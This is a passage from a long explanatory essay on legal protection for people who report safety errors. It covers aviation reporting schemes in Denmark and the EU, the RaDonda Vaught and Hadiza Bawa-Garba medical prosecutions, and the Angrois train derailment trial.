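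A controller who reports an incident within 72 hours cannot be prosecuted or disciplined for it, even if the error would normally be an offence. Patrick Hudson recommended this wide-ranging immunity to the Dutch. The immunity does not cover accidents, sabotage, substance abuse or gross negligence. Disclosing a report is an offence, and so is failing to report an incident. If a pilot reports a controller's mistake, the controller keeps his immunity only by reporting it too. The law therefore lowers r, the risk of punishment after reporting, and raises s, the risk of punishment for an error that is discovered another way.

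At Naviair, the watch supervisor puts each report in a locked compartment that only safety investigators can open. The investigators give a reporter's name to management only if they find substance abuse, gross negligence or a loss of competence. Management may then retrain a controller or withdraw his certification. Naviair regards these as safety measures, not penalties, but the distinction may matter little to a controller who loses his position.

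Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003), a paper for an ICAO conference, gives results from the system's first two years. Reports of operational events rose by more than 75% compared with the old flight occurrence reports. In 2002 the Danish aviation authority received 3,617 reports, including about 2,500 on flight operations and about 870 on air traffic control. The air traffic control category was new and covered events that had mostly gone unreported.

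The new category does not explain the 75% rise, because that figure counts only flight reports. The legal duty to report might explain it, since the duty began on the same day as the protection. Also, if reports were still at the 1998 level when the law took effect, a 75% rise would have brought them back to only about 88% of the 1996 number. The Danish figures are good evidence that the whole package worked, but they cannot show how much of the rise came from immunity.

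Reporting stayed at the new level, and Christensen counted 20,722 reports by March 2007, or about 3,700 a year. The reports also helped the authority investigate runway incursions, in which aircraft enter runways without permission. It ran a broad campaign in autumn 2002, and its analysis showed that the problem mainly affected leisure flying at one airport with a complicated layout and many training flights. Reported incursions by private aircraft rose from 23 in 2002 to 52 in 2003, then fell to 9 in 2006. Total reporting held steady over those years, so the fall probably reflects safer runways rather than people no longer reporting incursions.

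### The European regulation and its exception for criminal law

A 2003 directive required EU countries to set up similar systems. *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014) replaced it from November 2015. The regulation requires pilots, controllers, engineers, ground handlers and others to report significant safety events to their organisation within 72 hours of becoming aware of them. The organisation then has 72 hours to inform the authority. The regulation also puts a definition of just culture into EU law, worded almost the same as EUROCONTROL's.

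The protection applies to people mentioned in a report as well as to the person who wrote it. National databases must not contain names. Employers may not treat staff worse because of what a report contains, and staff can complain to a designated national body if an employer does so. Nobody may use a report in disciplinary or administrative proceedings against the reporter or the people it mentions. The limits on employers and on the use of reports do not cover wilful misconduct, or gross negligence that caused foreseeable damage or seriously compromised safety. The Dutch instruction defines gross negligence in the regulation's words. The ban on names and the right to complain have no such exceptions. According to the regulation's preamble, someone who intentionally fails to make a required report should also lose protection.

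The rule on prosecution has the same exceptions for serious misconduct, and it does not override national criminal law. Member states must refrain from starting proceedings over an inadvertent breach that they know about only because someone reported it, but this applies "without prejudice to applicable national criminal law". Suppose a controller reports that she cleared two aircraft to the same altitude, and nobody else noticed. If her country's law requires prosecutors to pursue every offence they learn about, the regulation does not release them from that duty. It also does not stop a criminal court from using her report as evidence. States may extend the protection against the use of reports to criminal and civil cases, but they do not have to.

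Her protection therefore depends on where she works. The Dutch instruction bars prosecutors from charging her on the basis of the report alone. In a country that has added nothing to the regulation, she is well protected against her employer but much less so against the state. Governments wanted to keep control of criminal justice, and according to the preamble, the regulation can achieve its aims "without interfering unduly" with national justice systems. The regulation does require safety and judicial authorities to agree in advance on how they will cooperate, which gives prosecutors and regulators a reason to meet before an accident.

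### Investigation records and the balancing test

A controller may also have to speak to accident investigators, whose records come under different rules. ICAO sets the international standards in annexes to the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation. Annex 13 covers accident investigation, and Annex 19 covers safety management, including reporting systems. Both restrict the use of safety records for other purposes, but a competent authority can release them after weighing the benefits against the harm to safety. Under Annex 19, this protection is a standard for voluntary reports but only a recommendation for mandatory ones.

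In the EU, Article 14 of Regulation 996/2010, quoted in full in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *RTL Nederland and RTL Nieuws* (2024), limits how safety investigation material can be used. Witness statements, investigators' notes, draft reports and cockpit voice recordings may be used only for the safety investigation. Air traffic recordings and occurrence reports may also be used for other work to improve safety. A court or other competent authority can release any of these if the benefits outweigh the "adverse domestic and international impact" on that investigation or future ones, but it may release only what is strictly necessary.

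If a captain in an EU country told investigators that he had been in a hurry, as the Haneda captain did, a judge could order the release of his statement even without evidence of a serious crime. This is a looser test than the one the Japanese unions read into ICAO's rules. The judge would have to weigh a better trial for a particular family against the future statements that people would shorten or never make. These are hard to compare, and a judge will seldom have figures for the lost or shortened statements, since few organisations have even LVNL's limited evidence.

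The test also does not cover the published report. Investigators must publish their findings without naming the people involved, but they can include protected information that is relevant to the analysis. The captain's remark about hurrying could therefore reach a prosecutor through the report, without a judge weighing whether to disclose it. The Zurich prosecutor used the public report on Fabian Hummel's incident in much the same way.

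### A drunken shift and a fatal crash

Suppose an airline captain reports that he flew drunk and lined up with a taxiway before correcting his approach. Nobody else noticed. Flying an airliner drunk is a federal crime in the United States, so NASA would send his report to the Justice Department and the FAA with his name on it, and he would get no waiver. Denmark excludes substance abuse from its immunity. The EU regulation has no separate rule for alcohol, but drinking before a flight would probably count as wilful misconduct or serious disregard of an obvious risk.

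The captain thus has every reason to keep quiet, and the systems lose his report because they don't protect him. That seems a reasonable trade-off, since an airline can find drunk pilots by testing them, but testing pilots won't reveal that two buttons are on the wrong panel. The exclusion creates a difficulty in Denmark, where the captain faces a fine if he doesn't report the incident and has no immunity if he does. The Saunders judgment, which the Dutch rely on, should keep his compelled report out of his own trial, but it would not stop prosecutors from looking for other evidence once they knew about the incident.

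Most cases are less clear than this one, so it matters who decides. EUROCONTROL's *Just Culture Guidance Material for Interfacing with the Judicial System* (2008) advises that settling who draws the line is more useful than refining the definition of gross negligence. In the American system, NASA's screeners decide whether a report describes a crime. At Naviair, the incident investigators decide whether to pass on a name. A controller can get to know either group before she needs them, but it is harder to get to know a prosecutor she may meet only once.

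Suppose an airliner runs off a runway, a passenger dies, the police arrive within minutes, and the captain files a report that evening. American rules exclude accidents from both the waiver and the anonymity, so NASA would pass his named account to the FAA and the accident investigators. Danish immunity excludes accidents too. The EU rule against proceedings does not apply, because the police did not learn of the crash "only because" he reported it. EU law still protects his report in disciplinary proceedings unless he was grossly at fault, but whether prosecutors can use it against him depends on national law.

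None of these systems would therefore have done much for the Haneda captain. They protect people best when an error had no serious consequences, which is also when the authorities are least likely to learn of it without a report. EUROCONTROL's guidance defends this arrangement by citing evidence that prosecuting someone after an accident does not make colleagues less willing to report incidents, even in the same organisation. If that is right, excluding accidents from protection does little to reduce reports of near misses. It could still do considerable harm to the accident investigation, and the same guidance warns that witnesses may become less willing to cooperate when a criminal case starts alongside it.

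### Secrecy and the public's right to know

Protecting reporters also hides information from the public, some of which has little to do with anyone's mistake. In January 2018 the Dutch broadcaster RTL asked its government for reports on Ukrainian airspace from 2014, the year a missile shot down Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine. RTL wanted to know what the authorities had known. The transport ministry found three reports in the Dutch database and refused to release them. RTL argued that the press, as a watchdog, should be able to obtain some information about a catastrophe of such public importance.

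The EU's Court of Justice ruled against RTL in January 2024, holding that neither the public nor the media have a right to see, in any form, information that authorities hold under Regulation 376/2014. The judges reasoned that people who report need to trust the authority to keep the information confidential, and that journalists remain free to look for it elsewhere. They also pointed out that states may publish anonymised reports, that courts can release investigation records after the balancing test, and that investigators can inform victims' families and must publish a final report. The European Court of Human Rights also sided with the Dutch government in 2026, in a separate case about cabinet papers on MH17 (Dutch News, *Government can keep MH17 cabinet papers secret, court rules*, 2026).

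The judges' concern about trust is realistic, because reports in Denmark fell by half after a forced disclosure. But the Danish reports had come from pilots describing their own flights, while RTL was asking what a government knew about a war zone. Most of the exceptions the judges listed also depend on a decision by the authorities, who may themselves be under scrutiny. The secrecy can also protect companies. The American aviation organisations agreed to support ASRS only after the FAA removed the names of airlines and the makes and models of aircraft from the database, so a passenger could not use it to learn which airline had a recurring problem.

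A reporting system can keep reports confidential without giving the regulator control over what the public learns. NASA publishes studies and de-identified information from ASRS, and in 1979 one of its reports contradicted the FAA's projections of near mid-air collisions. The Danish authority keeps individual reports secret but publishes an anonymised annual account. Since 2004 this has included the authority's analysis and what it did in response, which helps readers judge whether it acted on the warnings. EU law would allow the three reports on Ukraine to be released with identifying details removed, but the Dutch aviation act forbids it, and the Court of Justice accepted that a state may ban such releases completely.

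## Hospital staff convicted after fatal errors

Aviation's protections for reporters mostly don't cover fatal accidents, which the authorities would hear about anyway. A patient who dies of a hospital error may seem to have died of an illness, and only the staff involved may know otherwise. RaDonda Vaught, a nurse at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville, Tennessee, injected a patient with the wrong drug and told doctors about it the same afternoon. In 2022 a jury convicted her of homicide, which is extremely rare for an unintended medical error.

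### How the wrong drug reached the patient

Charlene Murphey, 75, entered Vanderbilt on 24 December 2017 with bleeding in her brain. Two days later she was alert and waiting for a PET scan. She told staff that she was claustrophobic, and a doctor ordered Versed, a sedative. Federal inspectors found that the order went into the system at 2:47 pm, a pharmacist approved it at 2:49, and at 2:59 Vaught instead took vecuronium from the electronic medication cabinet (Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, *Statement of Deficiencies and Plan of Correction*, 2018). Vecuronium paralyses the muscles, including those used for breathing, but leaves the patient conscious.

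Vaught was the unit's "help-all nurse", a role with no written job description, and she was also training a new colleague. The drug cabinet normally showed nurses only the drugs ordered for each patient. Vaught searched Murphey's list for Versed and found nothing, because the cabinet listed drugs by generic name and Versed's generic name is midazolam. She then used the override, which gave access to a much wider range of drugs for urgent cases. While talking to her trainee, she typed "VE" and chose the first result.

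A red box on the screen warned that overrides were for urgent orders. Vecuronium is a powder that a nurse has to mix with liquid, while Versed is already a liquid. Vaught turned the vial over to read the mixing instructions but did not check the name on the front. The red cap was marked "WARNING: PARALYZING AGENT". She put the vial in a bag she had labeled "Versed". Then she asked for directions to the scanning area, where she had never been, gave the injection and left.

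Other people could have prevented the death. ZDoggMD, a doctor's video blog, transcribed the inspectors' interviews with the radiology staff. The radiology nurses had declined to give the sedative because Murphey would need monitoring, but her own nurse told a technician that she would not need it. The technicians could see her on camera, but the image was too blurred to show breathing, and they thought she had closed her eyes because of the light. A transport worker eventually found her unresponsive, and the emergency call went out at 3:29. Staff restarted her heart, but she had severe brain damage and died early the next morning.

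The inspectors also faulted Vanderbilt because it listed vecuronium as a high-alert drug but its policies did not explain how, or how often, nurses should monitor a patient who had received such a drug. PSQH's safety analysis, *Safety Enhancements Every Hospital Must Consider*, adds that the hospital had no specific precautions for nurses taking vecuronium out by override.

Lawyers and witnesses disagreed about how unusual the override was. Vaught told the state nursing board that Vanderbilt had instructed nurses to use overrides because an overhaul of its records system was causing delays. Michigan Public (2022) reported her saying that Murphey's care alone had needed at least 20 overrides in three days. Ethan Gulley, a nurse who testified for the prosecution, agreed that nurses faced delays in late 2017 and could use overrides to avoid them. But the hospital's medication safety officer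 testified that the technical problems had ended weeks before the error, according to ICD10monitor's *Should Medical Personnel Self-Report Medical Errors?* Vanderbilt has neither confirmed nor denied that overrides were routine.

According to the cabinet's log, the pharmacist had approved the sedative ten minutes earlier, so a delay was probably not the problem that afternoon. Vaught probably could not find the drug because she searched for its brand name. But if nurses were overriding the cabinet every day, they had little reason to treat the red box as a warning. The Haneda controllers had similarly stopped relying on their runway alerts.

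### What the hospital did with her report

Vaught had handed the bag with the vial to Gulley, who noticed within about 15 minutes that the vial did not contain Versed. Vaught went into Murphey's room, where the doctors were discussing what had happened, and told them it was her mistake. She did not enter the injection in the patient's record, and later told the inspectors that a manager had said the new computer system would record it. Vanderbilt fired her on 3 January 2018.

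A hospital official told the inspectors that staff had informed the family early on of a drug error that had probably affected Murphey's breathing. Vanderbilt later negotiated a settlement that barred the family from discussing the death publicly. A doctor called the county medical examiner, who looks into unnatural deaths, but apparently said that Murphey had died from bleeding and that any drug error was "hearsay", according to WBIR's *Vanderbilt didn’t tell medical examiner about deadly medication error, feds say*. The death certificate gave a natural cause. Tennessee hospitals must report neglect of a patient to the state within seven business days, and the inspectors concluded that Vanderbilt had not done so.

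Vaught's admission led to a change inside the hospital. A working group met on 19 January, and from 1 March nurses could no longer override the medication cabinets to get vecuronium. But other hospitals with similar cabinets could not learn from the error because Vanderbilt had not disclosed it.

That changed later in 2018, when an anonymous tip reached the state health department and the federal agency. The agency threatened to end Vanderbilt's Medicare agreement on 9 December, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *CMS threatens to terminate Vanderbilt’s Medicare contract after fatal medication error*. Nashville Medical News reported in *Vanderbilt Comments on Patient Error, CMS Corrective Action Plan* (2018) that the agency accepted the hospital's correction plan on 29 November. Under the plan, nurses would have to type "PARA" to find any paralysing drug, a colleague would have to check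 the drug independently, and the screen would warn that the patient must be on a ventilator.

The health department had also alerted the Tennessee Bureau of Investigation. KFF Health News' *In Nurse’s Trial, Investigator Says Hospital Bears ‘Heavy’ Responsibility for Patient Death* describes the testimony of bureau agent Ramona Smith. Health officials had told her that Vanderbilt carried a "heavy burden of responsibility", but one of their lawyers said they could discipline the hospital only for gross negligence. Smith investigated only Vaught. The department at first closed Vaught's licensing case without action. It reversed that decision several months after officials met prosecutors in January 2019, and she lost her licence.

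At Vanderbilt, a nurse disclosed her error and the hospital did not pass it on, whereas the usual worry about prosecution is that staff will hide errors from their employer. For this, the hospital had to produce a correction plan but was not fined. In the model of the choice to report, an organisation in that position has a low s, the chance of punishment once somebody discovers the concealment. Shielding nurses from prosecution would not raise s.

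### The case for and against convicting her

Prosecutors charged Vaught with reckless homicide and abuse of an impaired adult, which together carried up to 12 years in prison. Under Tennessee law, recklessness means knowing of a serious risk and disregarding it, while criminal negligence means failing to notice the risk when that failure is a gross departure from ordinary care. On 25 March 2022 the jury convicted Vaught of the lesser offence of criminally negligent homicide, and of gross neglect of an impaired adult. The jurors evidently were not convinced that she knew she might be giving the wrong drug.

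She faced up to eight years in prison. On 13 May Judge Jennifer Smith gave her three years of probation with judicial diversion, which erases a first offender's conviction after successful probation. Court TV (2022) reported that prosecutors opposed the diversion but not the probation. At the hearing Murphey's son said that his mother would have forgiven Vaught but his father wanted the maximum sentence, according to KFF Health News' *No Prison Time for Tennessee Nurse Convicted of Fatal Drug Error*.

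Prosecutors called the case an indictment of one careless nurse, not of the profession, and counted ten separate errors. The medication cabinet may explain how Vaught came to be holding the wrong vial, but it doesn't explain why she injected the drug. Nurses are taught to check that they have the right patient, drug, dose, route and time. Vaught read the back of the label, so she also had time to read the front. She then walked away after giving what she thought was Versed, a sedative that can itself slow breathing. Under the substitution test, which considers what her peers would have done in the same situation, plenty of nurses might have used the override, but far fewer would have injected a drug without reading its name.

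The neglect conviction is harder to defend. The hospital's written policies did not explain how to monitor a patient after such an injection, and Murphey's own nurse had said monitoring was unnecessary.

Vaught's lawyer, Peter Strianse, argued that the hospital had made her a scapegoat to protect its reputation. Nursing and patient safety bodies focused more broadly on preventing errors. In *The Criminalization of Medical Errors Should Be a Wake-up Call*, Kedar Mate, president of the Institute for Healthcare Improvement, accepted that people who intend harm or are extremely reckless deserve stiff consequences. He argued that neither description fit Vaught, that she had reported her error at once, and that punishing an individual leaves the faults around her in place and makes colleagues less willing to speak up.

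Later mix-ups support his point about the faults. KFF Health News' *At US Hospitals, a Drug Mix-Up Is Just a Few Keystrokes Away* describes at least seven more incidents after Vaught's arrest in 2019 in which hospital staff typed three or fewer letters into a drug cabinet and gave, or nearly gave, the wrong drug. Requiring five letters makes this mistake much harder to make. One manufacturer, Omnicell, offered the five-letter search as an option in 2020, and another, BD, made it standard in 2022, the year of the trial. The publicity may have hastened the change, although safety specialists had already recommended it.

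Vaught's openness also made her easier to prosecute. In November 2018, about three months before her arrest, she told the inspectors by telephone that she had not rechecked the name on the vial. A lawyer would probably advise a nurse in her position to decline such an interview.

### Whether nurses stopped reporting

The American Nurses Association warned that criminalising errors could discourage staff from reporting them. Mate describes how a colleague asked a room full of clinicians whether they had reported an error or near miss, and about 90% raised their hands. When she asked who would report it today at the risk of prison, all but five hands went down. She was asking them to assume a risk that very few health workers have ever faced.

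The best evidence of what nurses thought comes from *This is an absolute witch-hunt for nursing, and nobody feels safe* (Dekeseredy, Haggerty and colleagues, 2024), which reports interviews with eight nurses at one teaching hospital soon after the verdict. All eight thought the publicity might affect whether colleagues reported errors promptly. Some described being disciplined or threatened with discipline over small mistakes that nobody would have noticed if they had not owned up. Much of their anger was at Vaught's employer, and one operating room nurse said the hospital had been allowed to "watch her burn".

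Eight nurses, recruited partly by word of mouth, are too limited a sample to estimate how many others have stopped reporting. Much of the fear also predates the Vaught case. Dekeseredy and colleagues cite an earlier survey by the Washington State Nurses Association, in which nearly a third of nurses were hesitant to report errors because of how managers reacted. Paradiso (2022) also writes in *Rebuilding trust in just culture* that nurses feared being individually blamed for system errors even before the verdict.

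Some nurses in the interview study said they no longer accepted spoken orders from doctors, even if that delayed treatment. Theresa Collins, a travel nurse, told KFF Health News that she would not override a medication cabinet for anything beyond basic saline. This caution might prevent some errors, but it could also harm a patient who needs a drug quickly.

Actual counts of reports are available from Pennsylvania, where the law requires hospitals and other acute care facilities to report both harmful events and incidents without serious harm. *Patient safety trends in 2021* (Kepner and Jones, 2022) gives the total for the year before the verdict, and a summary by the British charity Patient Safety Learning (2023) covers the following year. *Patient Safety Trends in 2023* (Kepner and Jones, 2024) and *Patient Safety Trends in 2024* (Kepner and Jones, 2025) give the later totals.

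| Year | Reports in Pennsylvania | Change on previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 288,882 | |
| 2022 (verdict in March) | 256,679 | −11% |
| 2023 | 287,997 | +12% |
| 2024 | 315,418 | +10% |

The pandemic is a likelier cause of the 2022 fall in reports than a chilling effect from the verdict. These totals count reports by the date on which a hospital filed them, and can shift when hospitals catch up on a backlog. Kepner found that, measured by when events happened, the hospital rate fell 5.4% in 2022 to 27.9 reports per 1,000 patient days. This was the third annual decrease in a row, so the decline had begun two years before the verdict. In 2023 the total recovered, and medication errors, the kind of mistake Vaught made, grew more than any other category as a share of all reports. If nurses had become afraid to report drug errors, that share should have fallen, unless the errors themselves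 became more common.

Other figures are consistent with this but are weaker evidence. Two large hospital groups, Hackensack Meridian Health and Cleveland Clinic, said staff reported more errors in the year after the verdict, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *What’s changed 1 year after RaDonda Vaught’s conviction?* But Hackensack had also made reporting easier and begun rewarding staff who reported near misses, and its Covid burden had eased. *Adverse events rose 19% in 2022, Joint Commission finds*, also from Becker's, describes a rise in serious events reported to the main US hospital accreditor, which warned against drawing trends from voluntary reports.

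None of these counts shows a decline that the verdict clearly caused, and no study seems to have measured one, but the counts do not rule out a smaller effect. Pennsylvania's total includes patients' falls and surgical complications, which nurses can often report without accusing themselves, so a drop in self-reported drug errors could go unnoticed. A better test would count only reports written by the person who made the error and compare Tennessee with other states. Any change was much easier to see at Schiphol, where LVNL was counting errors by a small group of controllers who knew the defendants.

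### Hadiza Bawa-Garba and the fear of written reflections

English doctors had a similar dispute in 2018, over a trainee paediatrician whose hospital's computer system had failed. Jack Adcock, a six-year-old with Down's syndrome and a heart condition, arrived at Leicester Royal Infirmary on 18 February 2011 with vomiting, diarrhoea and difficulty breathing. The trainee, Hadiza Bawa-Garba, had recently returned from maternity leave and was covering for an absent colleague as well as doing her own work. The consultant in charge was teaching in another city until the late afternoon.

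She thought Jack had gastroenteritis and gave him fluids, and he then seemed to improve. He actually had pneumonia, which had led to sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The hospital's computers were down, so the results of blood tests she ordered at about 10:45 am did not reach her until about 4:15 pm, and the system could not highlight abnormal values. An X-ray showing the pneumonia was ready hours before she looked at it and prescribed antibiotics. She told the consultant about Jack's results that afternoon but did not ask him to examine the boy, and he did not. When Jack's heart stopped that evening, she briefly halted the resuscitation because she had confused him with a patient who was not to be revived. The prosecution accepted that the pause did not cause his death.

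In November 2015 a jury convicted her of gross negligence manslaughter, the English offence of causing death through a breach of duty so bad that jurors consider it criminal. An early blood test had shown that Jack was dangerously ill, and prosecutors argued that any competent doctor at her level should have recognised this and called for help. Their case did not depend on the computers. She received a two-year suspended sentence, as did Isabel Amaro, a nurse convicted over the same death.

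In June 2017 a medical tribunal suspended Bawa-Garba for a year instead of striking her off the medical register, taking account of the hospital's failings. The General Medical Council (GMC), which regulates British doctors, appealed against its own tribunal's decision, arguing that the suspension undercut the jury's verdict. The High Court agreed in January 2018 and struck her off. Doctors raised more than £300,000 for her appeal, and in August the Court of Appeal restored the suspension. It held that the jury had decided how bad her conduct was that day, while the tribunal had to decide what would protect patients in future, and the state of the hospital mattered to that decision. She later returned to work under supervision.

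Many doctors were most alarmed by a rumour that prosecutors had used her written reflections against her. British trainees have to keep a portfolio describing their mistakes and what they learned from them, and some doctors said they would stop writing candidly. The Medical Protection Society, which had supported her defence, said the portfolio was not part of the evidence before the jury. The doctors were therefore partly mistaken about this case, but their fear was reasonable, because courts could order a doctor to hand over such notes. The society's correction probably reached fewer doctors than the rumour had.

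The government asked Norman Williams, a former president of the Royal College of Surgeons, to review how gross negligence manslaughter was applied in healthcare. In June 2018, his panel recommended clearer guidance on where the threshold lies, better expert witnesses, and investigations that consider working conditions as well as the individual. It also recommended removing the GMC's powers to demand doctors' reflective notes and to appeal against its tribunal's decisions. Doctors had feared that the notes would be used in criminal courts, but the panel did not propose preventing this. The government accepted the recommendations, but the GMC still had its right of appeal in 2024 because ministers had not legislated to remove it.

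### Immunity in Kentucky and protected investigations in England

In March 2024 Kentucky became the first American state to respond to the Vaught verdict with a law protecting health workers from prosecution, as Dekeseredy and colleagues note. House Bill 159 gives them immunity from criminal liability for harm arising from an act or omission in providing health services, except in cases of gross negligence or wanton, wilful, malicious or intentional misconduct.

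Kentucky's law might not have helped Vaught. The Tennessee jury found a gross departure from ordinary care, which is close to what Kentucky excludes from protection, so a prosecutor there could still bring a similar case and argue that the exclusion applied. The law probably does more for health workers whose errors were ordinary carelessness, although few prosecutors charge those anyway. Employers can still dismiss staff, and licensing boards can still act against them. Unlike the Danish aviation law, Kentucky's does not make immunity conditional on reporting the error, so a nurse who conceals a mistake has the same protection as one who admits it.

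The federal Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 protects information about errors, but not the people who made them. Hospitals can send accounts of errors to specialist organisations for analysis, and courts generally cannot obtain that material. A judge can examine it privately and release it for a criminal trial if it contains important evidence of a crime that is not reasonably available elsewhere. The law does not protect medical records or cabinet logs, so prosecutors could have used the log of Vaught's override even if her own account had been privileged.

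England gives stronger protection to a small number of investigations. The Health Services Safety Investigations Body, which began work in October 2023, investigates the causes of patient harm without assigning blame. It can require people to give it information, and disclosing what it holds is generally a crime. Its reports are not normally admissible as evidence in civil, criminal or disciplinary proceedings. The Swiss report on Fabian Hummel's incident had no comparable protection.

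The investigators may, however, disclose material to someone who can deal with a serious and continuing risk to patients. The High Court can also order disclosure if the interests of justice outweigh the harm to future investigations and to patient safety, a test much like the one for European air accidents. Police can still collect the original records and interview the staff themselves. The protection also does not cover hospitals' own inquiries into their errors, which are far more common. A doctor in Bawa-Garba's position today would probably give her first account to her employer, with no statutory guarantee that it would stay out of a criminal trial.

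In July 2025 a government-commissioned review by Penny Dash recommended moving the investigations body into the Care Quality Commission, which inspects hospitals and can prosecute them. Dash wanted fewer organisations overseeing patient safety. Staff might find it harder to trust a promise of secrecy from investigators who work inside a regulator with powers to punish. The same problem led the FAA to hand its reporting system to NASA.

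## Train and tram drivers prosecuted after derailments

Rail accident investigators in Spain and Britain work separately from the police, but drivers in both countries have still been prosecuted. On 24 July 2013 a train from Madrid derailed on a curve at Angrois, just outside the station at Santiago de Compostela. The derailment killed 79 people by the trial court's count, though others say 80. On 9 November 2016 a tram overturned on a curve near Sandilands junction in Croydon, south London, killing seven. Both drivers had lost track of where they were and reached the curve at more than twice the speed limit. Spanish judges convicted the train driver, and an English jury acquitted the tram driver.

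### A phone call before the curve

Francisco José Garzón had taken over the Santiago train at Ourense and was driving at about 200 km/h towards the Angrois curve, where the limit was 80 km/h. About six kilometres before the curve, the guard rang his work phone about a group of passengers for Pontedeume, a station further up the line. The times and distances below come from the Xulgado de Instrución n. 3 de Santiago de Compostela's *Auto* (2018), the order in which an investigating judge sent the case towards trial.

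| Seconds into the call | Distance to the curve | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.9 km | Garzón answers, at 199 km/h |
| 43 | 3.6 km | He passes the signal where he normally began to brake |
| 46 | 3.4 km | He passes a sign telling him to change the mode of the train protection system, and does not |
| 100 | 0.4 km | Last sound of his voice on the call |
| 101 | 0.35 km | He realises where he is and pulls the emergency brake, at 195 km/h |
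| About 107 | 0 | The train enters the curve at 191 km/h |

The train derailed 185 metres into the curve at 179 km/h. Garzón had driven the line 59 times and knew about the curve, but he had to rely on memory because no trackside sign gave advance notice of the lower speed limit.

The train had a dead-man's device, which stops the train if the driver collapses and no longer presses its pedal or buttons, but Garzón was awake and talking. It also had ASFA, an older Spanish system that reads beacons near the signals and brakes a train that passes a red signal or goes over 200 km/h. That evening the signals were clear and he was doing 199 km/h. Earlier in the journey the ASFA alarm had sounded twice when he went slightly over the limit, and each time he slowed down. Automation complacency explains little here, since ASFA had never slowed the train for that curve.

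The newer European system, ERTMS, could have braked the train. A witness told the Congreso de los Diputados, the lower house of Spain's parliament, that ERTMS continuously checks the speed allowed at each point and brakes the train if it is going too fast. The original design extended the track equipment to kilometre 88, beyond the curve, but a later change ended it at about kilometre 80, four kilometres before the curve. In June 2012 the train operator, Renfe, asked to switch off the ERTMS equipment on board this type of train because it kept failing. Andrés Cortabitarte, director of traffic safety at the infrastructure manager, Adif, agreed. The investigating judge found no risk assessment for either change.

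Experts disagree less about the first decision than about the second. With ERTMS working as far as kilometre 88, the train would have braked whatever Garzón was doing. With only the on-board equipment restored, the train would have left ERTMS territory before the curve. The main safeguard would then have been the handover, when the driver must acknowledge the change of system or the train brakes. Two specialists quoted in *Why has Andrés Cortabitarte (Adif) been acquitted in the Angrois trial?* (Bustos, 2026) thought the on-board equipment would have stopped the train in time. That seems likely, since Garzón missed the sign for the ASFA change, but it is not certain. Around the start of the call he had pressed a button to acknowledge a section of line without power, and he might have acknowledged the handover out of habit too.

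### Warnings that nobody acted on

José Ramón Iglesias Mazaira, a Renfe manager of drivers, warned his superiors in writing in December 2011, the month the line opened, that the curve was dangerous. Antonio Lanchares, then Renfe's safety director, testified that he first heard of the warning in January 2014, six months after the crash. According to Metropolitano's *Angrois la curva habría estado protegida*, he said that a safety office in another division had handled the paperwork for opening the line. Asked why that office did nothing, he could only guess that its staff "considered the risk acceptable". He also suggested that Iglesias Mazaira could have taken the warning to the regional safety committees.

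Iglesias Mazaira used a recognised channel to report a hazard, not an error of his own. Confidentiality, use protection or immunity would not have changed what happened to his warning.

Bustos writes that after trials in 2010 and 2011, engineers from Ineco, a public engineering company, also advised against running these trains without ERTMS. Railvolution's *Verdict reached on Angrois derailment* adds that contractors had identified the curve as a possible derailment risk and recommended covering it with ERTMS.

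In 2008 a train had already derailed at Medina del Campo while doing 155 km/h where the limit was 90. Lanchares testified that Renfe then proposed beacons wherever the speed limit dropped sharply, but that CIAF, Spain's rail accident investigation commission, did not take up the idea. CIAF recommended working on drivers' attitudes instead. Lanchares had reason to shift attention to others, because he had asked for the on-board ERTMS to be switched off, but the European Union's rail agency made much the same criticism. It noted that CIAF had investigated six accidents between 2008 and 2013 and responded with advice about drivers' behaviour, although the accidents shared features with Angrois such as excessive speed, a curve and no beacons.

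Ignoring a warning can also discourage later ones, even if no one is punished. In the model of the choice to report, an operator whose expected benefit B is 1 will report as long as the risk from reporting is below 2%. If her last few reports were ignored and B has fallen to 0.1, she will report only if that risk is below 1.1%.

### Two defendants and one conviction

At various points the investigating judges had several dozen Adif managers and technicians under suspicion, but only Garzón and Cortabitarte went on trial. In July 2024 Judge Elena Fernández Currás convicted both of causing the 79 deaths and 143 injuries through gross professional negligence, and sentenced each to two and a half years in prison. According to Crónica Económica, she held that Garzón had failed to take the most elementary precaution of checking where he was before answering a non-urgent call. She found that Cortabitarte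 had not assessed the risk of relying only on the driver's attention at the curve.

On 23 January 2026 the provincial court in A Coruña acquitted Cortabitarte by two votes to one and upheld Garzón's sentence. No further appeal is possible. The prosecutors began the trial asking for the same punishment for both men, but by the end they supported Cortabitarte's acquittal (Praza Pública, *Dúas xuízas dan a última palabra sobre Angrois*, 2026).

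The majority reasoned that no Spanish or EU rule in 2011 clearly required the extra risk study. They also thought nobody had proven that a study would have led anyone to restore ERTMS or protect the curve. They did not want to judge a 2011 decision by what happened in 2013. The dissenting judge, Marta Canales Gantes, replied that European standards did require an assessment before the line opened. She wrote that Cortabitarte had signed the safety certificate without checking that the line complied.

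The argument about proof also applies outside Spain. The court had a data recorder and 101 seconds without braking as evidence against Garzón, but to convict Cortabitarte it had to be nearly certain what colleagues would have done with a study that nobody wrote. The less a manager looks into a risk, the harder it is to prove that looking would have helped, so criminal liability tends to fall on the last person in the chain even when the judges accept that others failed. Garzón fits Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone only in part, because he controlled the train and could have braked. But he is the only person held criminally responsible in a final judgment.

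Fernández Currás is asking the government to pardon him. The judge who convicted him supports a pardon. In a submission described by González (2026), in *La jueza que condenó al maquinista del Alvia apoya ahora su indulto*, she argued that his negligence was serious but very brief, and that the appeal court had not changed her findings about poor signalling and missing protection. Prosecutors support a partial pardon because he has a chronic lung disease, cares for his disabled mother and has waited so long, according to elDiario.es' *Fiscalía se muestra a favor de un indulto parcial al maquinista* (2026). In October 2026 a judge postponed his imprisonment while the government considers the request.

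Later that month, two trains collided at Urda, in the province of Toledo, killing 69 people. The transport minister, Óscar Puente, pointed to an "inexplicable" order from the control centre that let one train continue at normal speed towards another stopped on the same track. Praza Pública's *Non foi só erro humano, pero só un home foi condenado* (2026) compares this with 2013, when attention also focused immediately on the driver.

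### What investigators found at Croydon

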